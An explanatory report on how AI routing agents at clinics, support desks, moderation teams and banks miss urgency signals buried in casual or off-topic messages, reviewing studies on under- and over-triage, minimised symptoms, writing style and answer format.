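# How AI Agents That Sort Incoming Requests Should Handle Buried Signs of Urgency

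## What a routing agent does and how urgency gets buried

Support desks, content moderation teams and medical clinics receive more written messages than their staff can read promptly, and many of them use software to read the messages first. A routing agent is an AI system that reads an incoming message and decides which queue, person or automatic reply should handle it, and how soon. Older agents are classifiers trained on thousands of labelled messages. Many newer ones are large language models with a prompt that describes the available categories.

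Routing is straightforward when senders say what is wrong and how bad it is, but some do neither. A buried urgency signal is content that calls for fast action but is phrased casually, played down, only implied or mentioned within a routine request. An agent that misses the signal files the message with the routine ones, where it may wait for days. Most of the measured evidence on this problem comes from health care and applies to shops and online platforms only by analogy.

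### The path of one message

A message arrives by email, web form, chat or patient portal (the secure site where patients write to their clinic). The agent reads the text, sometimes with the sender's account or medical record, and attaches one or more labels. The organisation's rules then use the labels to assign the message a queue and a priority. Finally, a person answers or the system sends an automatic reply.

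Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, documents one common kind of routing agent. For each new ticket, or customer request, its model predicts the intent (what the ticket is about), the language, and the customer's sentiment on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative. Each prediction has a confidence value, and tags on the ticket pass the results to rules the client has written. In Zendesk's examples, a client can answer a password problem with a help article, send refund requests to refund specialists, and raise the priority of tickets that report a scam. Priority in these examples depends on topic. A scam report moves up because someone decided in advance that scams are urgent, while a refund request stays where it is regardless of what else the customer wrote. Clients can also send tickets with negative sentiment to priority support, but this does little for customers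 who write politely.

*Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger system with clinical stakes. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system, trained language-processing software on more than 20,000 messages that experienced triage nurses had annotated. The software labels messages by content area and sends them to a teleservice representative, a medical assistant, a pharmacist or a physician. Between April and August 2023, it processed 4.7 million messages. It marked 7.6% of them "emergent", for expedited review, and gave 22% no label. Regional staff resolved almost a third of the messages they evaluated before they reached an individual doctor's inbox. The software predates the use of large language models for this job but follows the same sequence of steps.

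### Why organisations automate the first reading

The main reason is volume, and the best figures come from American patient portals. Jane Long and colleagues at NYU Langone Health studied records from hospitals and clinics that use software from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in June 2026. According to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026), patients wrote 0.99 messages per active patient in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. Office visits also rose, from 2.37 to 2.77 per patient, and telephone calls fell by only 6%, so the messages added to the existing work. The number of active patients grew too, from 94 million to 140 million according to NYU Langone Health. Multiplying patients by messages per patient gives a rough total of 93 million messages in 2020 and 350 million in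 2025. An editorial in JAMA asked health systems to evaluate AI tools for drafting and triaging messages before adopting them widely.

Without such tools, a busy reader tends to take messages in the order they come. For *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* (2024), Apathy, Hicks and colleagues interviewed 11 primary care clinicians at MedStar Health, an American health system, and watched them work. Six did not prioritise messages within the ordinary sections of the inbox, reasoning that every message needed an answer eventually, so sorting only added time. The inbox had a section for priority items, but patients could not send anything to it.

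One clinician in *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* (Lanham, Leykum and Pugh, 2018) gives new patients a standard text asking them to keep urgent matters out of the inbox, but patients do not always comply. The study found that three of 70 message threads from veterans' clinics in south Texas raised urgent matters, such as suicidal thoughts or severely uncontrolled blood pressure. Staff resolved two by telephone. The third still appeared unresolved after the researchers searched the medical record. The sample is small and dates from 2013, when the clinics had only just begun to use messaging, so it shows that patients do send such messages but is weak evidence of how often.

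A slow queue can do harm even when the sender hides nothing. On 14 November 2023 Allan Hamilton emailed his family doctor's practice in England to report breathing difficulties and ask for advice. Digital Health's *Patient died after GP surgery took three days to respond to email* (2024) reports that the practice replied on 17 November to ask whether he still needed an appointment, and that two days later he was found unresponsive at home. He died of pneumonia. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Allan Hamilton* (2024) reproduces the coroner's report, which concluded that he would probably not have died when he did if there had been effective scrutiny and medical advice on the first day. People handled that inbox without AI. It is often fairer to compare a routing agent with a queue like this one, which nobody has sorted well, than with an attentive doctor who has time to spare.

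### Counting misses and false alarms

An agent can rate a message as less urgent than it is (under-triage, or a miss) or more urgent than it is (over-triage, or a false alarm). The usual measures of both errors come from a table of four counts. In this invented example, 1,000 messages arrive, 50 of them truly urgent, and the agent flags 135 as urgent.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
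| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are urgent (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of urgent messages that the agent flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that the agent leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent (40 of 135, or about 30%).

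Precision changes with the base rate even when the agent's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were urgent, the agent would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Precision would drop to about 7%, and staff would open about 13 flagged messages for each real emergency. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in either case. The agent in the table sorts 895 messages correctly, while an agent that flagged nothing would get 950 right.

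The ten urgent messages the agent missed are in the routine pile, with everything else it did not flag. Nobody has a reason to look for emergencies there, and a supervisor who looked anyway would have to read about 87 messages for each one found.

Clinicians also disagree about which requests are truly urgent. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a service of the non-profit Noora Health that receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp. Two of its clinicians independently labelled 769 real queries as emergency or non-emergency, using the same patient information, and agreed on 83%. The senior clinician's label settled the rest. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* that notions of urgency also vary with specialty, experience and location, so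 a sensitivity figure from one clinic depends on what that clinic considers urgent.

### How senders bury urgency

Three invented messages illustrate the problem in three settings.

- The charger message, to an online shop: "Hi, I'd like a refund on the laptop charger from my last order. It charges slowly and the casing is scorched on one side. Can the money go back to the same card?"
- The joke report, to the moderators of a gaming platform: "Can you mute this guy? He spams the chat with memes all day. Now he says he's bringing a knife to the meetup on Saturday lol, he's obviously kidding, but the spam is really annoying."
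- The refill message, to a clinic: "Could you renew my blood pressure tablets? I have four left and I use the same pharmacy as before. Also my chest has been a bit tight since yesterday, probably just the cold weather. Thanks!"

In all three, the danger is an aside in a request about something else. This appears to be common in medicine. In the Kaiser Permanente data, 148,357 of the 359,144 messages that the software marked emergent, or 41%, also carried the medication label. That overlap is only a rough indication, because a patient who writes mainly about a frightening symptom and mentions a drug in passing would also get both labels.

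Casual or vague wording can also hide a danger, even when that danger is the whole point of the message. Patients rarely use clinical terms. Noora Health's clinicians compiled 745 phrasings that patients use for 184 symptoms, including "fits" for a seizure. Other messages leave out details the reader needs. *MATRI* (2026), a paper on a maternal-health assistant in India, describes incoming questions as often short, with incomplete information about symptoms or the stage of pregnancy.

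Minimisation means playing down a danger without giving any new fact that reduces it, as in "Probably just the cold weather." An agent should give weight to a statement like "The doctor who examined me this morning found nothing wrong," because it does provide such a fact. The joke report is more complicated because the person vouching that the threat is a joke did not make the threat.

Sometimes a message is clear, but its urgency depends on the sender's record. A fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. Under Noora Health's rules, reduced movement of the baby counts as an emergency in the second and third trimesters of pregnancy but not in the first. An agent that sees only the text cannot make such distinctions unless the sender includes the missing detail, and even then the decision may be poor. LBC's *Accessing GP services online could pose risk to patient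 safety, probe finds*, a news report on an English safety investigation, describes a patient who reported a skin problem through an online form and noted a history of skin cancer. Administrative staff triaged the form, a doctor spoke to the patient by phone and made a non-urgent referral, and the symptoms worsened during the wait. The shop's equivalent would be a charger from a batch with known faults, which the agent could discover only from the order history.

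Signs of urgency can also be spread across several messages. By default, Zendesk's model predicts intent and sentiment from the first message of a ticket, and clients must turn on a setting to update the prediction with each reply. If the customer mentions the scorched casing only in a second message, the ticket may already be in the refund queue with its priority fixed. Noora Health's system also triages one message at a time. One of its rules treats leg pain in pregnancy as an emergency when it occurs with swelling and redness. If a woman reports the pain one day and the swelling and redness the next, both messages could fail to trigger the rule.

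Slang and mixed languages can also bury urgency. Noora Health's patients write in seven languages, usually in Roman script, and often mix them within a phrase, as in "bachcha move nahi kar raha", which is Hindi and English for "the baby is not moving". The system translates every query into English before checking for symptoms, because romanised spelling makes language models less reliable on this task. Game moderators have a similar problem, since players talk about killing both as part of the game and, occasionally, as a threat.

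### Why a single label favours the stated request

Many routing agents have to choose one label per message. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to building such agents with the company's Claude models, includes a sample prompt in which the agent must identify the customer's "core intent" and may choose only one intent per request. A prompt in *RAILS* (2026), a paper on grouping tickets by topic, requires exactly one label for every ticket and a topic label in cases of doubt. Under either prompt, "medication refill" is the correct label for the refill message, because the patient asked for a refill and most of the words concern it. An agent that chose this label would pass a test of label accuracy.

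Classifiers that output probabilities can also bury urgency. The probabilities across labels add up to one, so if "refill" receives 0.85, all the other labels together receive 0.15, and the agent acts on the largest. These probabilities estimate what the message is mainly about, not whether it mentions a danger, so "refill" can still receive the highest probability when the message almost certainly mentions one.

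An experiment on mixed prompts gives some support to this worry. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) interleaved mathematics and programming problems in five known proportions and checked whether each classifier's probability of "mathematics" followed the true share. For two of the four methods, the probability changed less than the mixture did. A third, which relies on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, was the weakest overall and the most sensitive to which part came first. The fourth tracked the mixture fairly well, with a typical error of about 0.1. The prompts contained no customer or patient messages, so applying the result to an aside in a refund request is an inference.

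Better topic labels would not reliably separate urgent messages from routine ones. Apathy and colleagues give the example of "logistics", a common category that can include a request for an urgent appointment during a flare-up, a cancellation, and a note that the patient will be ten minutes late. Allowing several labels per message helps more, and Kaiser Permanente's software gave two or more to 29% of messages, but a system may still have to choose among them. In the Cabinet Office's *Multi-intent distressed call*, a British government demonstration, a caller lists five problems. The software takes up the four it has identified with the most confidence and holds the fifth for a follow-up. Confidence measures how surely the model has recognised an issue, so a missed bin collection, stated outright, can score higher than a hint of danger. The demonstration also adds a safeguarding flag to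 the case, separate from the topics.

The obvious fix is a separate output for urgency, which some designs include. The routing model in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a paper on a customer-service agent in live use, picks one of seven topic labels and also produces a routing signal, such as a cue to hand the conversation to a person. *KumbhDoot* (2026) describes a public-service assistant for mass gatherings that checks each query against a list of emergency phrases before selecting one of 26 intents. Such a list is fast and easy to inspect, but one that contained "chest pain" could miss "my chest has been a bit tight".

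Once urgency has its own output, the organisation still has to decide how faint a hint justifies escalation, which means sending the message to a faster queue or to a person with authority to act. It has five main options. It can have the agent escalate any message whose estimated probability of urgency is above a cut-off, chosen by weighing how bad each kind of mistake would be. It can have the agent hand a message to a person whenever it is in doubt. It can let the model extract the facts and use fixed rules to make the decision. It can have the agent rank the whole queue by urgency instead of dividing it into urgent and non-urgent messages. Or it can have the agent question the sender before sorting the message, for example by asking the sender of the refill message how the chest feels now.

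## How casual wording affects the sorting of patient messages

All five options depend on how well the first reader, whether a person or a model, notices a danger that the sender describes casually. The largest study of how clinic staff sort patient messages suggests that writing style influences them too.

### How clinic staff respond to writing style

In many American primary care practices, messages to a doctor first go to a shared pool, where a nurse or medical assistant decides whether to deal with them or pass them on. Mitchell Tang of Columbia University and colleagues studied 3.6 million message threads that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians in one large academic health system between 2021 and 2023. epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026), a synopsis of their paper in JAMA Network Open, reports that someone on the care team answered 77.5%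 of the threads, but the clinician the patient had written to answered only 32.0%.

The chance of reaching that clinician varied with features that have little to do with medicine. Of the messages that greeted the clinician by surname, 38.7% got through to that person, but only 25.7% of those without a greeting did. Messages of more than 200 words reached the clinician 49.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for those of 4 to 25 words. Messages with question marks, exclamation marks or a positive tone were more likely to reach the clinician, and those with the word "please" were less likely to. Reading level made no difference. Roughly 29% of messages have no greeting, according to Medical Economics. The refill message in the previous section has no greeting and is 35 words long, so it resembles the messages that were less likely to reach the clinician.

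Tang's team measured who replied, not whether emergencies were missed. If a nurse read about the tight chest and phoned the patient within minutes, the thread would count as never having reached the doctor, whereas a reply from the doctor four days later would count as a success. The effect of length is also hard to interpret, because patients with complicated problems write more. The effect of a greeting is easier to interpret because a greeting carries no medical information.

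Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than White patients to hear from the clinician they had addressed. Writing style accounted for 48% of that gap, and message content for 5.7%. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds*, Tang suggests that staff who must judge urgency quickly may understandably let style influence them. A routing agent trained on their past decisions could learn to do the same.

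Emergency departments keep better records of actual misses. Sax and colleagues (2023) audited 5.3 million American emergency visits and found under-triage in 3.3%. Triage nurses in those departments could see and examine the patient, so this rate is a benchmark for favourable conditions. The 3.3% is also a share of all visits, including minor ones. By the same measure, the agent in the previous section's table would have an under-triage rate of 1% (10 of 1,000 messages), even though it missed 20% of the urgent messages.

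### Changing the words and keeping the facts

Experiments can separate the effect of wording from that of illness. Records of real messages cannot, because people who write differently may also have different problems. For *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made nine altered versions of each of 61 cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender. Others added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or lower case. A small language model wrote an "uncertain" version, with hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of", and a "colourful" one full of exclamations and intensifiers.

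GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then answered the patients' questions. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource. Language models can give different answers to identical text, so the researchers also reran the original messages and counted only the change beyond that variation. For a subset of cases, they treated clinicians' answers as correct. The table gives the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points above the rerun.

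| Version of the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.1 |

Hedging often changed the advice but produced fewer harmful changes than colourful language did. This fits poorly with the simple theory that models miss danger because patients understate it. Patients who wrote with more feeling were also more likely to lose care they needed. Overall accuracy did not change, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the models are brittle and do not claim that any particular change of style reliably shifts the advice in one direction.

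The hedged messages also only partly represent buried urgency. The patient is still asking about the symptom, with some "maybes" around it. None of the nine alterations put a symptom inside a request for something else, the way the refill message does.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) added a human comparison. It used 100 cases from the same two sources, each in its original form and in four rewrites: gender swapped, gender removed, hedged and colourful. The four models were nearly the same as before. The human readers, whom the paper often calls clinicians, were 36 medical students. Three students judged each version, and none saw two versions of the same case.

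The models were much more cautious than the students. They almost never recommended managing at home, while the students did so far more often (an average gap of about 37%). The models also favoured tests and referrals in nearly every case. A clinic using them would probably have had more trouble with false alarms than with missed urgent cases.

*The Medium is the Message* also concludes that style affected the models more than the students, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The comparison uses mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the rewritten one. The students scored higher on nearly every comparison. However, a reader who gives almost every case the same answer cannot score high, even if rewriting a case never changes their answer. A model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and answers the original and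 the rewrite identically scores only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it in half of all cases and switches one answer in five scores about 0.28. The models' low scores on home care may therefore partly reflect their uniform caution. The paper's direct counts are better evidence that style affects the models.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* also tests how summaries affect the people who read them, using 100 cases from medical examinations and dermatology. GPT-4 turned each case into a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarised the patient's side. Students who read the summaries recommended home care over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and allocated about 20% fewer tests and other resources. The models' recommendations stayed roughly the same. The summaries may have left out or softened details that the students needed. If so, a routing agent that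 passes on a summary could hide a sign of urgency that was plain in the original message.

### Played-down symptoms and ChatGPT Health

Neither of these experiments included minimisation. The main source on it is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on 7 January 2026, and the researchers began testing it two days later.

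Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added test results and examination findings. The team presented each of the resulting 60 vignettes in 16 forms, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included an "anchoring statement" from family or friends playing down the symptoms. In each of its 960 answers, ChatGPT Health had to give a short explanation and choose one of four lettered levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already set the correct level. They accepted only one level for half the vignettes (the clear cases) and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half (the edge cases).

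ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. A typical explanation was that the patient could still speak in full sentences, so the attack did not look immediately life-threatening. In a later round of testing with four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the service sent all 128 cases to the emergency department. The misses therefore occurred in emergencies that were still developing, where the reader has to work out what is likely to happen next.

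Errors were also common at the other end of the scale. For patients who could safely have stayed at home, 64.8% of ChatGPT Health's responses recommended more urgent care than needed. This over-triage rate was 95.3% without test results and 34.4% with them. Most routing agents in a clinic would see messages that describe symptoms without test results.

The odds ratio for minimisation is 11.7. This is the odds of any change in the recommended level, up or down, in an edge case with the anchoring statement, divided by the odds without it. It does not mean that a friend's reassurance makes a missed emergency nearly twelve times as likely. The recommended level changed in 32 of 240 responses with the statement and 8 of 240 without it, and those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, and its 95%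 confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that 21 of the 40 changes, just over half, were towards less urgent care. In edge cases both neighbouring levels were acceptable, and only three of the 480 responses fell below the lowest safe level. In the clear cases that needed prompt care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with the reassuring statement and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that reassurance from friends can change a borderline decision, but not that it made ChatGPT Health miss more emergencies.

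Adding routine information had a less predictable effect. ChatGPT Health sometimes displays a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. In one scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. In another scenario, adding the results increased the banner's appearances from 7 out of 16 to all 16. The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 suicide vignettes. The first scenario is worrying for anyone designing a router, because the danger was the same in both versions and only the harmless information had changed.

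The reviewers' objections limit what the headline figure can show. One pointed out that real users write long, unstructured messages and that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled them. Another objected that the service had to answer by choosing a letter and that the study included few emergencies. The same reviewer doubted that the 960 responses counted as 960 separate tests, because changing race, gender and the other factors seldom altered the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged these limits but argued that clean, complete vignettes were the easiest conditions for the service, so it was unlikely to do better with incomplete messages from the public.

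### Answering with a letter or in sentences

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, rejected that argument. Patients leave things out, describe symptoms indirectly and emphasise the wrong ones, but in ordinary use a chatbot can ask questions, so there could be more misses or fewer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected the exam-like format had caused many of the errors, and they tested five newer models on 17 scenarios of their own.

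The clearest result came from an asthma case. Each model received the same clinical facts 50 times. In 25 runs it was told to answer with a letter from A to D, and in the other 25 it could answer in sentences. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
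| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is a good defence of a chatbot, which normally answers in sentences. It is less reassuring about a routing agent, which has to choose a label because messages are queued by label. Three of the five models gave the right advice in their own words but the wrong letter when they had to choose one. If the same happens in a clinic's inbox, how long the patient waits will depend on the wrong letter.

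A designer could let the model write its advice first and have a second step turn the advice into a label. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did roughly this to score the answers in their wider comparison of exam-style and natural messages. Two language models read each free-text answer and assigned it to a level, and they agreed with each other 94.7% of the time. Natural messages with free-text answers raised accuracy across the 17 scenarios from 63.6% to 70.1%, a much smaller gain than in the asthma case. Putting the explanation first may not be enough on its own, since the template that Ramaswamy's team used already asked for an explanation before the letter and the misses still occurred.

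The same researchers also tried the original prompts from the ChatGPT Health test, and the free-text format did not help. They used the symptom-only asthma message with both the anchoring statement and the obstacle to care. With the full exam-style prompt, two of the five models recommended emergency care. When the researchers removed the exam instructions and left only the substance of the message, none of them recommended it in either of two attempts. Ten answers are too few for a reliable rate, but of all the tests described here, this is the closest to a real emergency that someone has played down.

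To isolate the effect of the anchoring statement, the researchers also ran all 16 forms of the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis messages through two models, using the exact original prompt. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 13 of 16 runs without the statement and in 3 of 16 with it. This is stronger evidence that minimisation is harmful than the odds ratio of 11.7, because both cases were clear emergencies and the recommendations became less urgent. However, only one of the two models was affected, and the two cases were selected because ChatGPT Health had failed on them. A clinic would have to test its own model to find out whether it is affected.

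The models did not always do worse on shorter, more casual messages. When they had to answer with a letter, the five models together got 10 of 25 answers right for the clinically worded asthma case, 12 of 25 for a version in everyday language, and all 25 for a very brief version like one a patient might type in a hurry. The longer versions may have contained more of the reassuring details that ChatGPT Health had focused on, although the clinical version also came with different background instructions. Across all 17 scenarios, the order was reversed. Accuracy was 68.0% for clinical wording, 66.1% for everyday language and 61.2% for the brief version, a difference that chance could explain.

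The reply also has weaknesses. Language models graded the free-text answers and wrote the scenarios, though a clinician directed and reviewed the writing. The researchers could not use ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested general models from the same company and its competitors. They showed that the format can cause misses, but did not measure how many of the original 33 it caused.

### Real messages from an epilepsy clinic

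A test on real patient messages had more favourable results. For *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues at the health system Mass General Brigham randomly selected 503 messages sent to an epilepsy clinic between 2016 and 2020. Five neurologists labelled each message as urgent or non-urgent. Six models then classified the messages, using a prompt with instructions to judge medical urgency and disregard interpersonal tone. The models were given only the text of each message, with no examples or medical record.

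All five neurologists agreed on 384 messages, and five of the six models caught every urgent message among them. The reported percentages imply that only 13 of these messages were urgent, so the 95% confidence interval for those five models' sensitivity runs from 75% to 100%. Including only messages the doctors agreed on also makes the test easier, because they are likely to disagree about messages whose urgency is hard to see.

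Using the majority's label for all 503 messages brings back the harder cases. GPT-5 still caught 98% of the urgent messages, but it also flagged about a fifth of the non-urgent ones (a specificity of 79%). GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, raised few false alarms (a specificity of 95%) but caught only 57% of the urgent messages. If GPT-5's rates held for the 1,000 invented messages in the previous section, it would catch 49 of the 50 urgent ones and raise about 200 false alarms, so staff would open about five flagged messages for each urgent one.

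That is strong performance for a first reader, and it comes from real patient messages. However, the neurologists recorded only urgency and topic, not whether a danger was stated plainly or mentioned in passing. A high overall score could hide poor performance on buried signals if few of the urgent messages contained them.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between a 52% miss rate and a 2% miss rate may come from what counts as a miss. ChatGPT Health sent all 33 of the emergencies it under-triaged to the second-highest level, a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Those answers would have counted as correct in a system with only two queues if the urgent one covered anything that needed attention within two days. The epilepsy test had two categories. An organisation cannot apply a sensitivity figure from either test to its own system without checking how quickly its urgent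 queue moves, because two days is too slow for a patient with worsening asthma.

Instructions probably matter too, though less than they first appear to. The epilepsy prompt included an instruction to look for urgency, but the ChatGPT Health prompt also included a question about how soon the patient should act. In the other experiments, the models answered a health question or were asked directly about treatment or urgency. No model was asked only to name a message's topic, as many routing agents are, so those agents may miss dangers more often than these models did.

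The two studies also selected cases differently. Ramaswamy's team chose scenarios to test extreme and borderline cases, while the epilepsy researchers took messages as they came. Of the six clear emergencies in the first test, four were textbook cases and two were still developing. Developing emergencies could be rare in an ordinary inbox. A random sample therefore gives a better picture of a clinic's average week, but difficult cases are more useful for studying how a system handles messages where a mistake could lead to a death.

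Specialty is another plausible reason. Patients at an epilepsy clinic have a known diagnosis, and many of their urgent messages are likely to concern a few recognisable events, such as a new seizure or a bad reaction to a drug. Messages to a general practice cover a much wider range. In the ChatGPT Health test, under-triage in the clear cases was 87.5% for lung problems and zero for heart problems, although most specialties had only one or two vignettes. Messages to a shop or a gaming platform differ even more from those to an epilepsy clinic, and none of these figures can replace a test on the organisation's own messages.

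The choice of model makes a large difference even when everything else is the same, as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 20B on the epilepsy messages shows. The two experiments on style used GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old. But age and size do not explain everything. According to the test log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 Mini was among the five models that missed nothing on the unanimous epilepsy messages.

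Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The questions differ from those in the January test, so the lower rates do not show that models have improved. Each model over-triaged between 5% and 7% of its 150 responses, far below ChatGPT Health's rate for non-urgent cases, so the best of these models kept both kinds of error fairly low on the same questions.

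## What goes wrong at support desks and in moderation queues

Customers who write to a support desk may not know that their message is urgent. For example, a customer asking about a late delivery of medicine might also mention a rash. The company may have to report the rash to a regulator, and whoever reads the message has to spot that without the customer's help.

### Side effects mentioned in passing

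Companies that sell medicines hear about side effects through helplines and inboxes meant for orders, insurance and refunds. The EU's medicines directive gives them 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect, and 90 days to report a non-serious one that happened in the EU. The reporting period starts when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, learns the basic facts. A message that sits in a billing queue for two weeks can use up nearly all the time allowed for a serious case.

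In 2012, British inspectors reported that the drug maker Roche held some 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme that nobody had assessed for possible side effects, including 15,161 reports of deaths. The European Medicines Agency (2012) explains that the programme helped patients with insurance cover and reimbursement, and recorded every death regardless of cause, partly to manage payments and shipments. Roche had the information, but the part of the business that held it used it for other purposes.

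People handled those reports without AI, and the agency did not know whether a medicine had caused any of the deaths. Roche later said the true numbers were much lower, according to RAPS (2013), a professional body for regulatory specialists. The European review eventually cleared the medicines, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*, but the failure was that for years nobody could have known whether they were safe.

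Language models can now do some of this reading. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies of models that detect, sort or document side effects. Another review, *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, describes a test on cancer patients' records in which a model had a sensitivity of about 95%, a specificity of about 94% and a precision of only about 15%. These figures imply that roughly 1% of the visits involved a side effect of the kind the model was meant to detect. Staff would open six or seven flagged records for each real case, which may be reasonable when the alternative is reading every record.

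The 95% figure is probably too optimistic for customer messages. The clinicians who write medical records usually name the drug and the symptom, but a customer might write "please cancel my next delivery, those pills and I don't get along", which names neither.

### Product hazards inside refund requests

The first section's message about a charger with a scorched casing could also start a legal deadline for reporting. American rules require manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a seriously hazardous defect. A firm that is unsure may investigate first, normally for up to ten working days.

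One scorched charger may not be enough to show a defect, but five from the same batch might be. If a routing agent labels all five complaints "refund", five different employees may each approve a refund and close the ticket without anyone noticing that there were five. The customers get the refunds they asked for, but some may still be using the charger.

A shop's agent will probably raise more false alarms for each real hazard it catches than the medical studies would suggest, because hazard reports are likely to be much rarer among refund requests than side effects are among cancer patients' records. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 refund requests mention a real hazard, and that an agent matches the 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity of the cancer test. It would catch nine or ten of the hazards and raise about 6,000 false alarms. To be usable, the agent would need a far higher specificity or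 a quick second check on the messages it flags.

### Fraud and distress in messages to banks

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, asks firms in its guidance to make sure that frontline staff can recognise and respond to signs of vulnerability. Its *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) lists using AI to spot these signs as good practice but gives no accuracy figure. The FCA examined monitoring at 29 firms, and most could not show that they effectively tracked vulnerable customers' outcomes and acted on them. Such firms would struggle to tell whether an AI detector was helping.

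With scams, the practical deadline is the payment, because money that has left the account is hard to recover. The victim may also still believe the scammer. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who tells the bank about paying an urgent electricity bill of about $500 with gift cards. The customer thinks this is an ordinary bill, but the gift cards are a sign of a scam because real utility companies do not ask for them.

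Ma's team trained a classifier, EARS, to recognise the type of scam from what a customer says, and compared it with language models that had only instructions and a few examples. A security company had generated the test conversations from real fraud-investigation calls. EARS identified the scammer's broad tactic correctly 84% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4, the best of the language models. When the first evidence of a scam appeared, EARS picked the right specific scenario out of 18 only 56% to 58% of the time. One more reply from the customer raised that by 11 to 16 percentage points. A routing agent that reads a single message has to decide without that reply.

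These figures measure how well a system identifies the type of scam in calls where the bank had already flagged a payment. They do not measure the sensitivity or precision of an agent that has to find the gift-card customer among thousands of people asking about their bills.

A system at NatWest, a British bank, comes closer to that task. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that questions customers and sorts their cases into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A second component looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs them to a better channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. Its precision and recall were both above 90% in all the main hand-off situations. However, the test used set trigger phrases, so the result shows that the component reacts to wording its designers had thought of,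 which may not include a message like "it doesn't really matter about the money any more".

The NatWest team also found that a language model rated the emotional side of conversations poorly. Its ratings agreed with those of the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. A bank that used a model to check for missed distress could therefore still overlook some of it.

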